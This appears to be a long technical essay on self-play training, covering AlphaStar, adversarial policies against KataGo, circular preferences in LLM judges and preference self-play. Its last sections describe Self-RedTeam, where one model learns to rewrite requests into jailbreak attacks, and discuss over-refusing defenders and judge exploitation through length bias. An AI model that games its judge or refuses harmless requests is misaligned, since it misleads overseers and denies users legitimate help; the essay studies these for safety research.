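| Half the first method, half the third | 1,540 | 71% |

On average, then, some earlier version beat the plain self-play agent more often than not. The standard setup has the same score, 1,540, in both experiments, so the self-play agent presumably also had the imitation start and the KL penalty. If so, shared weights, a shared start and a penalty together didn't prevent forgetting. Noise makes the lowest of many win rates look a little worse than it really is, but that applies to all four methods.

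The Elo scores, which measure playing strength, did not reveal the problem. Plain self-play scored only 21 points below the best method and far above both methods that used only past opponents.

### Training against the past

In plain self-play, an agent forgets how to beat its earlier strategies because it trains only against its current self. Once an agent in rock-paper-scissors has moved from rock to scissors, it no longer faces rock, so training doesn't penalize it for losing to rock.

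Fictitious self-play keeps the old opponents. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, write the underlying rule as

new average = k/(k + 1) · old average + 1/(k + 1) · best response

where k counts the rounds and the best response is the policy that does best against the opponent's average so far. Suppose that average starts as pure rock. The best response is paper, so the average becomes half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response to that, because scissors would lose to the rock half, and the average moves to one third rock and two thirds paper. Only now does scissors do as well as paper. The old rock delays the switch, and over many rounds the average approaches one third of each move.

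With neural networks, the average can be a collection of frozen copies. The agent saves a copy of itself at intervals. In each game, it plays against a copy drawn at random from all those saved, then updates on the result. The convergence guarantee again applies to the mixture of copies. The latest agent is only a response to that mixture, and in the example above it always plays paper, so it always loses to scissors.

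Drawing opponents equally wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats almost every time. Prioritised fictitious self-play, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced, estimates the agent's win rate x against each frozen copy and picks that copy with probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Take three copies that the agent beats 95%, 70% and 40% of the time, with p = 2. The weights are 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.36, so the agent plays the three copies in about 0.6%, 20% and 80% of its games. Equal sampling would give each a third. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, x falls and that version returns to the schedule.

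The full AlphaStar system added agents to find weaknesses. Main agents, the ones meant for release, spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on prioritised past opponents and 15% on opponents that had exposed a weakness or they had forgotten how to beat. "Main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the pool could beat. Main exploiters restarted from the imitation policy each time they added a copy of themselves to the pool. In the smaller test setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824.

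By the end of training, the pool held almost 900 frozen players, all descended from the three imitation policies. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three players in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 200 cycles included only main agents, and about 3,000,000 included at least one exploiter, a ratio of 15,000 to 1. Exploiters made up most of the pool, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Judging by how often each type saved a copy, groups of three with an exploiter should outnumber those without one by about 30 or 40 to 1.

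So a common starting point did not prevent cycles. The exploiters started from the same point as the main agents and still formed millions of cycles, because their training rewarded them for beating particular opponents. The main agents mostly avoided cycling, and judging by the results of plain self-play, this seems to be largely because of the opponents they trained against.

### Which part of a game goes in circles

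Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that every symmetric zero-sum game, including the preference game, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. This gives a way to separate progress from cycling. In the transitive part, each policy has a rating, and the payoff is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part, each policy's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents.

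In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, for example, answer b has a payoff of 0.4 against a, c has 0.4 against b, and a has 0.3 against c. An answer's rating is its average payoff against all three answers, itself included, which is about −0.033 for a, 0 for b and +0.033 for c. Subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves 0.367 for each win, so the game is almost pure rock-paper-scissors, with c very slightly better than a.

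Plain self-play works well on the transitive part of a game, where a policy that beats the current version also beats all earlier ones. On the cyclic part, it may still lose to some earlier versions. How a game divides into these parts also depends on which policies are included and how heavily each is weighted, because the ratings are averages over opponents. A judge's preferences could therefore look transitive among the answers a model usually gives but cyclic among those it learns to give later.

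Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two highly circular games, including Colonel Blotto, in which players secretly divide coins among several areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Judged by its last agent alone, self-play did worse than three methods that train against mixtures of past agents. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, it slightly beat two of the three methods in Blotto but still came last in the other game. In Blotto, then, earlier self-play agents had useful strategies that the last one lacked.

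### Does a pretrained model start above the cycles?

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are most common at middling skill. There are few ways to play a game nearly perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to play at a middling level. The title describes the shape you get by stacking strategies by strength and making each level as wide as the number of strategies there that beat each other in circles.

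To check this, they sampled about 1,000 agents in each of several games, such as Connect Four and Go on tiny boards. The agents were search programs that looked different distances ahead, and some of them tried to lose. The researchers computed an equilibrium over all the agents, set aside the agents it used as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The middle clusters were the largest. They then simulated training against a group of fixed size, replacing its oldest member each time with an agent that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled in every game. Above a critical size that varied by game, almost every run reached the best strategies.

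Pretraining may reduce the number of opponents needed for training to converge. Czarnecki and colleagues study an idealised game in which strategies fall into strictly ordered layers of skill. They prove that training converges if the group of opponents is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies and at least one member is above the largest layer. Imitation learning starts an agent higher up, where the layers are smaller and fewer opponents are enough. But a model of middling skill starts where the layers are largest, and a weaker one still has to climb through them. Plain self-play uses a group of one, so the theorem covers it only where a layer contains a single strategy. AlphaStar's imitation policies were better than most human players, but agents trained from them by plain self-play still lost to earlier versions of themselves.

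The shape is also less certain for StarCraft than for board games. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that their StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's own pool, whose later members trained to beat the earlier ones, so the data may reflect AlphaStar more than the game. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found that the number of circular relationships in this pool correlated strongly with strength, unlike in board games such as Hex.

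I expect the spinning top to fit preference games even less well, because the theory behind it depends on games with many moves. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies by having players use their early stones to signal their strategy, then win or lose on purpose accordingly. Two models can't do this when each writes one answer without seeing the other's. Among the one-move games they examined, Blotto had the opposite shape, with clusters that kept growing as skill rose. Written answers may behave similarly, because judges probably agree that a wrong answer is worse than a right one but disagree more about which of two good answers is better. Circular preferences may therefore be most common among the best answers.

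### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go should be a favourable case for self-play. The rules determine who wins, both players see the whole board, and programs have played far better than people for years. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, trained one network against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained other networks purely to beat it. Freezing the opponent makes the attacker's task much simpler. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can treat other players as part of a fixed environment only while they aren't learning.

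Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers prevented KataGo from making such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained another. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

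| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 positions | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and the adversary still loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

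This is a cycle, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the adversary. But KataGo didn't cycle through these strategies during training. Plain self-play was unlikely to produce an opponent that plays Go badly but in a way that exploits KataGo's weakness, so the weakness remained while KataGo kept improving. Tests against KataGo's earlier versions might well have missed it too, because none of those versions was trained to find it.

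Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the idea that play becomes transitive at high skill. The result contradicts the idealised version of that idea, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. But the clusters that Czarnecki and colleagues measured in practice satisfy a weaker condition, that a higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one. A weak strategy can still beat one particular strong player under that condition.

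Defences have helped only partly. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched 32 positions per move. The adversary was then trained further, which took about half as much compute as its original training, and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at that search level, and 56% against the May 2024 one at 65,536 positions. These win rates are lower than before, so KataGo's extra training made the attack harder, but training against known attacks didn't prepare it for new variations of them.

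This problem also occurs in games other than Go. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) varied the positions of the ball and players in simulated football and found situations that TiZero, a leading program, handled worse than other policies did. Some of these situations involved the offside rule.

### How far the comparison with language models goes

A StarCraft game involves thousands of actions, and the ring attack in Go takes many moves to set up. In most preference self-play, each copy writes one answer and the comparison ends, so neither copy can build up an attack over several moves. This removes one source of weaknesses, but circular preferences can still occur because they need only three answers.

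The rewards differ more. In Go, an adversary can win only by exploiting its opponent, because the scoring is correct, but in preference self-play an answer can also win by exploiting the judge. An adversary trained against a language model might therefore find answers that the judge overrates, which would reveal little about the model's own weaknesses. AlphaStar's researchers could run thousands of games between two versions and trust every result, whereas noise in a judge's decisions makes a real cycle harder to tell from chance.

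The AlphaStar comparison of opponents ran for ten billion steps, while the SPPO runs lasted only three rounds. A short run gives a policy less time to forget its early strengths, so the 46% figure may overstate the danger of forgetting for language models as developers train them now. But a short run also gives self-play less time to find and fix weaknesses, and KataGo still had weaknesses after a far longer run.

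## Do language models cycle in preference self-play?

The best-documented training runs show no clear case of cycling. Some models got worse as self-play went on, but these declines look more like overfitting or exploiting the judge. These runs are only weak evidence that language models don't cycle, because most last about three rounds and their tests could easily miss a cycle.

### How often are preferences circular?

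Self-play converges whenever one answer beats all the others, so it can only cycle if the judge's preferences run in a circle among the best answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that an answer that beats all the others always exists when preferences over a list of answers contain no circle. Such an answer can also exist when weaker answers beat each other in a circle.

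Many studies of intransitive preferences test whether a single score per answer can explain how strong each preference is. This test is stricter because preferences can fail it without forming a circle. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives an example in which people prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60% and B to C about 88%. A beats both rivals, so there is no circle. But if A is slightly better than B, and B is far better than C, then A should beat C much more than 60% of the time. Xing proves that scores can reproduce the percentages only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Here they sum to about 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

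A reward model trained on equal numbers of these three comparisons ranks B first, because B's large wins over C raise its score. Self-play would converge to A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found the same kind of difference in a simulation where 40% of voters ranked three options R, G, B and the rest ranked them B, R, G, so that B beat each of the others 60% of the time. Training on a reward model led to R almost every time, while a method that looks for the preference game's equilibrium settled on B. So self-play may be the better method when a single score fails, with no risk of cycling.

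The evidence on human raters is mostly of this stricter kind. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, drawn from 32 chatbots, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The votes differed from what a single score per chatbot would predict by more than sampling noise would explain. Xing suggests that people notice some differences between answers more easily than others, so a weak preference can hide a large difference in quality. Because the votes compare whole chatbots across many prompts, we can't tell from them how often people rank three answers to one prompt in a circle.

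Three papers directly count cycles in model judges' preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard set of test prompts, and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, did something similar with long answers to factual questions. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o's preferences cycle on a third dataset, Nectar.

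| Judge | Source | Intransitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. For instance, Jahan and colleagues excluded triples whose first two results already ruled out a cycle, so their rates would be lower as a share of all triples.

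A judge that tossed a coin for each pair of three answers would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of results are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not do much better. On over 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on at least one pair. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but it still produced some circles where order made no difference. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but more intransitive.

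Xu and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo's highest intransitivity rate, 8.5%, when the three models were about equally good. Preference self-play compares answers from a single model, so it probably resembles this case more than the others. Better judges or better training data may lower the rate. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that filtering a judge's training data reduced the judge's intransitivity by 13.78%.

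Newer models still fail the stricter test. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They used four wordings of the question and presented each pair in both orders. No single ranking with random noise explained the choices, even when wording and order stayed fixed. Some of the failures were cycles. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

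Chawla and colleagues suggest that one model can behave like a group of voters with different rankings, as in the earlier example of three groups whose pooled preferences form a circle. This fits some of their results better than others. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet its choices still failed the test. In another task, models chose which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of about 4.5 rankings there, but the true answers form a single order, so the extra rankings presumably reflect ignorance more than plural values.

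It's hard to infer the risk of cycling in training from these rates. Triples understate the risk in one way, because a larger set of answers is less likely to include one that beats all the others. If a judge chose at random, there would be no such answer in 25% of sets of three and 69% of sets of five. Real judges are far more consistent, but a model can give far more than five answers.

Averaging over prompts hides circles. Xu and colleagues found no circles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts. A language model could therefore cycle on, say, 5% of prompts while its overall win rate kept rising.

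### What happened in training

The runs fall into four groups:

| Result | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Cycling | The three-answer game of Liu and colleagues, which involves no language model |
| Decline, probably for other reasons | Repeated DPO and IPO over three rounds, and INPO over 42 |
| Gains in every round | SPPO, and the rebuilt version of Direct Nash Optimization |
| Not tested | Whether a model trained for many rounds returns to its old answers on individual prompts |

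*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (SPPO) has the most useful comparison over a few rounds. All three methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and trained on about 20,000 prompts per round. PairRM, a model of only 0.4 billion parameters whose preferences can be circular, judged the responses during training. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo also picks the winner.

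| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters per answer, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Repeated DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Repeated IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

SPPO also improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct in every round, from 22.9% to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8%. It worked well even with noisy estimates, as Mistral still reached 28.3% in round 3 when SPPO estimated each win rate from two answers instead of five.

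Repeated IPO lost ground in two consecutive rounds, but it does not appear to have been cycling, as it does in the three-answer game. In a cycle, some later checkpoint would lose to an earlier one under PairRM, the judge used in training. PairRM preferred each newer checkpoint to the older ones for all three methods, and by round 3 it even preferred the IPO model to the SPPO model. The SPPO paper suggests that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers, which fits the growth in answer length from 1,676 characters at the start to 2,760.

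Self-play can also damage skills that the judge doesn't measure. Over three rounds of DPO, the model's score on GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. SPPO's average over six benchmarks peaked in round 2 with Mistral but rose throughout with Llama. These tests have fixed correct answers, so a falling score on them isn't evidence of circular preferences.

The decline of repeated DPO seems to depend on the setup. Snorkel's separate three-round DPO run, with the same starting model and judge, reached 26.4%. According to the SPPO paper, the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization is also essentially repeated DPO. Yet Tsai and colleagues' rebuilt version improved throughout its three rounds, possibly because of its better judge and the teacher's answers.

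Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, tried to make use of circular preferences. Their judge gives each answer y a score r(y) and a list of numbers v(y), and computes the strength of a preference as

r(y) − r(y′) + v(y)·W v(y′)

where the matrix W makes the last term change sign when the answers swap places. The scores represent a ranking, and the last term represents circles. An earlier design used only the last term. Huang and colleagues prove that, at any fixed size, there are some circles for which that design can't represent an answer that beats every member. This could matter for self-play, because a judge that can't represent an overall winner might cause cycling where people's real preferences would not.

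They then trained with a version of SPPO that starts from the ranking and gradually adds the circular preferences. It peaked at 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than SPPO with either simpler judge. Modelling circular preferences seems to help, but a peak score doesn't show whether the policy later moved away from its best answers.

### Forty-two rounds of self-play

Liu and colleagues ran a much longer experiment with COMAL, their method that periodically moves the reference policy. They started with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model that had already had some training on example answers, and split the roughly 64,000 instructions in the UltraFeedback collection into six parts. In each round, the model wrote five answers to every instruction in one part, a judge model called Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B compared every pair of answers to the same instruction, and the first model trained on the best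 and worst answers.

The model went through the whole collection seven times in 42 rounds. Each round takes about five hours on eight graphics processors, so a run of this length takes almost nine days, which helps explain why long runs are rare.

INPO, which keeps its reference model fixed, began to decline after the fifth pass through the instructions. With the weaker of two penalties, it had already stalled between the second and fourth passes. COMAL shared the first two passes of that weaker-penalty run, then updated its reference model and kept improving until the sixth pass. The table shows how each method's best and last checkpoints did against three fixed models, with winners picked by the judge used in training.

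| Opponent | INPO, weaker penalty | INPO, stronger penalty | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 73.7% → 68.6% | 77.0% → 70.4% | 74.5% → 74.5% |
| Model trained once with DPO | 66.2% → 61.1% | 69.8% → 63.0% | 70.6% → 67.8% |
| Model trained once with IPO | 66.5% → 59.9% | 67.8% → 61.6% | 68.8% → 65.1% |

Both INPO runs lost 5 to 7 percentage points against every opponent. Cycling would more likely produce gains against some opponents and losses against others, just as a player who switches from rock to paper does better against rock and worse against scissors. Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had converged or overfitted. Overfitting is plausible because the model was seeing the same instructions for the sixth or seventh time.

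COMAL deteriorated less, though its win rate also fell against two of the three opponents. Its average win rate across all the methods rose from 60.9% to 61.0% between the best and last comparisons, but only because the INPO models it faced had become worse.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that COMAL's best checkpoint beats every other method's best checkpoint. Its narrowest win is 51.3%, against INPO with the weaker penalty. On a test of 805 prompts, chance alone moves a win rate near 50% by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models could easily be equally good. COMAL's last checkpoint beat those of the two INPO models 56.8% and 58.4% of the time, which is better evidence for COMAL.

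The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of moving the reference, because Liu and colleagues cut the nominal step size from 500 to 100 at the same time to make training more stable. Small steps alone were not enough to prevent a decline, since INPO with the stronger penalty used a step size of 100 throughout and still declined. But a run that reduced the step size midway without moving the reference would have been a useful control.

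Under the training judge, the best checkpoints of the seven methods form a single ranking with no cycles. COMAL comes first, followed by the two INPO models, repeated IPO, the models trained once with IPO and DPO, and the initial model. This suggests that differences in general quality mattered more than cyclic preferences in this experiment. However, Liu and colleagues didn't publish a full comparison of each run's later checkpoints with its earlier ones. A cycle among the strongest answers might barely change the results against three weaker opponents.

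### When the judge should have called a tie

Self-play can also go wrong when the judge finds nonexistent differences between responses. *S-SPPO*, an ICML 2026 paper, attributes instability to this error.

Suppose a model at first gives two paraphrases equally often, and the judge prefers the first 90% of the time. The first paraphrase's win rate against the model's current mix is always 0.4 higher than the second's. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 1, each round multiplies the odds of the first paraphrase by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. After ten rounds, the model gives the first paraphrase 98% of the time.

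The model has lost variety without improving in quality, but it hasn't cycled, because it moved in one direction and would stay where it ended up. If the judge had called a tie, both paraphrases would have kept their probabilities. *S-SPPO* forces such ties between answers that mean the same thing and adds a safeguard against the model collapsing into repeated outputs.

Errors of this kind can still cause a cycle among three paraphrases. If the judge chooses arbitrarily between each pair, its verdicts will form a cycle a quarter of the time, and the policy could then rotate through three wordings of one answer. A convergent learning rule would stop the rotation, but the preferences would still be meaningless, so correcting the judge is the better remedy. Allowing ties may not be enough, because position bias and intransitivity both increased when Xu and colleagues let their judges declare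 ties.

### Self-play against human answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* introduces a method called SPIN. It avoids circular preferences because it always ranks human-written answers above the previous checkpoint's instead of using a judge. The SPPO paper describes SPIN's update as a form of DPO.

The target therefore stays the same whatever the model does. If the model's answers had the same distribution as the human ones, the two sides of each pair would be statistically indistinguishable, so the average update would be zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the best move depends on the opponent's policy. Because SPIN's target is fixed, it is a poor test of whether preference self-play cycles, even though its opponent is an earlier copy of the same model.

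Another reason SPIN can be unstable is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between how much the two answers' log-probabilities have changed since the start of the round. Suppose the human answer's log-probability falls from −100 to −105, while that of the model's own answer falls from −80 to −95. The loss decreases because the model's answer fell by 10 more, but the human answer has become about 150 times less likely.

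*SPACE*, the 2025 paper on self-play fine-tuning, attributes unstable training to this reliance on gaps. It replaces the loss with one that treats human and generated answers separately. SPPO's loss has a similar advantage because it gives the winning answer a target above its previous probability and the losing answer a target below its own.

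## What happens when one model plays two opposed roles?

Sharing weights between two opposed roles doesn't make their contest stable. The roles need different policies, so the proof that one learner can replace two doesn't apply. A shared model saves memory, but training it in one role also changes how it plays the other.

The best-studied case is safety training. The attacker role writes prompts meant to make a model answer badly, the defender role answers them, and a judge model scores the result. Developers want a defender that refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones.

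### Two policies in one network

The equal-role proof applies only when the players can swap roles. An attacker and a defender can't, because the attacker chooses among prompts and the defender among answers.

Having two copies play twice, swapping roles in between, formally restores the symmetry. But Biggar and Shames's result on such doubled games implies that the attacker and defender within each copy still behave like two separate opponents, including any cycles or chaos that would arise between them.

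That result assumes that training can adjust the two halves of the policy independently. In a neural network they share parameters, so an update to one half usually moves the other. Matching pennies shows the effect. Let a be how far the matching player's probability of heads lies above 1/2, and b the same for the other player. Suppose that an update that raises one player's probability raises the other's by ρ times as much. With small gradient steps and a suitable unit of time,

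rate of change of a = b − ρa

rate of change of b = ρb − a

The terms without ρ come from each player's own update, and the terms with ρ spill over from the other player's. The quantity a² + b² − 2ρab stays constant, so for any ρ between −1 and 1, players who start close enough to the equilibrium go round a closed loop, as they do with separate weights, where ρ is 0. Sharing weights only slows them down, and at ρ = 0.9 a lap takes about 2.3 times as long as it does with separate weights.

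If ρ is exactly 1 and the players start with the same policy, their updates cancel and neither policy changes. Two players who both show heads 70% of the time will keep doing so, and training will look stable even though a new opponent could easily exploit either of them.

### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains all the parameters of one model as both attacker and defender. (A different Liu team developed COMAL.) The attacker gets harmful and harmless requests in equal numbers and rewrites each one to make the defender's decision harder. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The judge then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

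The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts otherwise, and the attacker receives the opposite. If both rewards are 1, and complying with a harmful prompt always produces a harmful answer, the defender's totals are:

| | Defender refuses | Defender complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2 | −2 |
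| Harmless prompt | 0 | +2 |

When the defender can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, the game resembles matching pennies. The attacker does better with harmless prompts against a defender that refuses, and with harmful ones against a defender that complies. Self-RedTeam removes most of that choice by fixing the mix of requests and rewarding the attacker for keeping each request's original intent. With an even mix, a defender that can't tell the prompts apart gets an average reward of 1 by refusing everything and 0 by complying with everything, while one that can tell them apart gets 2.

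The training code normalises each role's results separately, subtracting that role's average and dividing by its spread. Liu and colleagues found this critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards. It also avoids the exact cancellation described earlier, which occurs when both players' grades go into one group. Training also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

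A theorem guarantees that at equilibrium every answer the defender gives is safe, at least according to the judge. If the defender gave an unsafe answer, worth −1, to some prompt, an attacker could hold it to −1 by always sending that prompt, so the equilibrium attacker must do at least as well. But under the theorem's assumptions, a defender that refuses everything earns 0. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

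The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A language model samples its answers, and in that case the same argument shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. This still rules out unsafe answers on prompts where no answer can earn more than zero, but on other prompts good answers could offset occasional bad ones. Liu and colleagues also state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

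The measured gains are substantial. The table compares Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before training, after training the defender alone on fixed prompts, and after self-play. Both training runs also included ordinary helpful answers. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Before | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
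| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its prompts ended up using a single tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

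During training, the defender started poorly and improved steadily while the attacker's success fell. This pattern doesn't suggest cycling, but a falling success rate could mean either a stronger defender or a weaker attacker. The defender did get stronger, because in outside tests with three automated attack methods and three sizes of Qwen model, attacks succeeded about 31% less often, in relative terms, than before training. This is good evidence for training against an opponent that adapts, but it is little evidence about the effect of shared weights, because an attacker with its own weights would adapt too.

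### The defender that always refuses

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, object that the guarantee also covers a useless defender that refuses every prompt. They keep the theorem's assumptions that a refusal earns the defender 0, an unsafe answer earns −1 and a safe answer earns at least 0. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can earn more than 0. The defender then can't do better than always refusing, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

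An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with everything else, is also in equilibrium with that attacker. Both defenders earn 0, so training against this attacker doesn't favor the ideal one. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, extend the result to conversations with several turns. They propose choosing the most helpful defender among those that never fail, which makes helpfulness a separate goal instead of relying on equilibrium to produce it.

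The objection is correct about the theorem but weaker against the training method, which includes harmless requests and penalises refusing them. Liu and colleagues treat these additions as limits on the players' policies, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and say that the guarantee then applies unchanged. But their proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. The proof therefore requires some permitted defender whose reward never falls below zero, and that defender must be able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

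Over-refusal also occurs in practice. A version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning before each answer left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering only 53% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, even though training penalized refusing harmless requests. The full method, which includes private reasoning and practice on helpful answers, reached 94%.

### Do the two roles' updates collide?

La Malfa and colleagues' other criticism is about shared weights. Let r be the defender's reward, y_A the prompt, y_D the answer and θ the shared parameters. They define the two roles' objectives as

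J_D(θ) = E[r] and J_A(θ) = E[−r]

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. They then write the combined update as

∇J_D + ∇J_A = E[ r · ( ∇log π(y_D | y_A) − ∇log π(y_A) ) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term makes well-rewarded answers more likely. The second makes prompts less likely if the defender handled them well.

The two sides of this equation can't be equal in general. J_A is −J_D for every θ, so the full gradients are exact opposites and the left side is always zero. The right side is the update that results when each role learns only from the text it wrote and treats the other's text as fixed, which is how Self-RedTeam trains. Call the two parts

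g_D = E[ r · ∇log π(y_D | y_A) ]

g_A = −E[ r · ∇log π(y_A) ]

The update is then g_D + g_A, while the full gradient of J_D is g_D − g_A.

This affects the next step of the paper's argument, which considers an update for the defender alone. The paper shows that this update changes J_A in proportion to the inner product of ∇J_A and ∇J_D, which is positive when the two directions agree and negative when they conflict. It concludes that if the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also raises the attacker's objective. Under the paper's definitions this can't happen, because J_A is the negative of J_D, so the inner product is minus the squared length of ∇J_D.

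A corrected version of the argument uses each role's own part. Apply g_D + g_A to the shared weights, then test each updated role against the other role's old version. For small steps, and per unit of step size,

defender's gain against the old attacker = |g_D|² + g_A · g_D

attacker's gain against the old defender = |g_A|² + g_A · g_D

With separate weights, each role's first-order gain would be the squared length of its own part. Sharing weights adds the overlap g_A · g_D to both gains, so both roles learn more slowly when the parts conflict. For example, if both parts have length 1 and their overlap is −0.6, each role gains 0.4 instead of 1. Both roles learn faster when the parts agree, as might happen when a better understanding of harmful requests helps with writing them and with refusing them.

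A developer wouldn't see this slowdown in the score, because when both roles update, J_D changes by |g_D|² − |g_A|² whether or not the roles share weights.

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that a shared model learns to avoid prompts it already handles well, and so stops looking for stronger attacks. But an attacker with its own weights would also drop prompts that fail, so only the overlap between attacker and defender is specific to sharing weights.

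*Reflections and Fragments*, whose authors include two of Self-RedTeam's developers, measures that overlap. The researchers had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model play both roles in 500 conversations, half of them harmful, and calculated the cosine between the two roles' updates. The cosine is −1 if the updates point in opposite directions, 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they point in the same direction. It averaged −0.010 on harmful prompts and was negative in 66% of those conversations. When the researchers removed the rewards and simply made each role's own text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059, so the conflict comes from the opposed rewards, not the kind of text each role writes.

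The two roles' updates conflict slightly. Applying both to the same weights lost about 0.9% of the squared length of their sum. If the two parts were equally long, each role would learn about 1% more slowly per step. If they differ in length, the role with the shorter gradient loses a greater share of its progress. Rewarding only the final outcome instead of each turn increased the conflict to −0.057.

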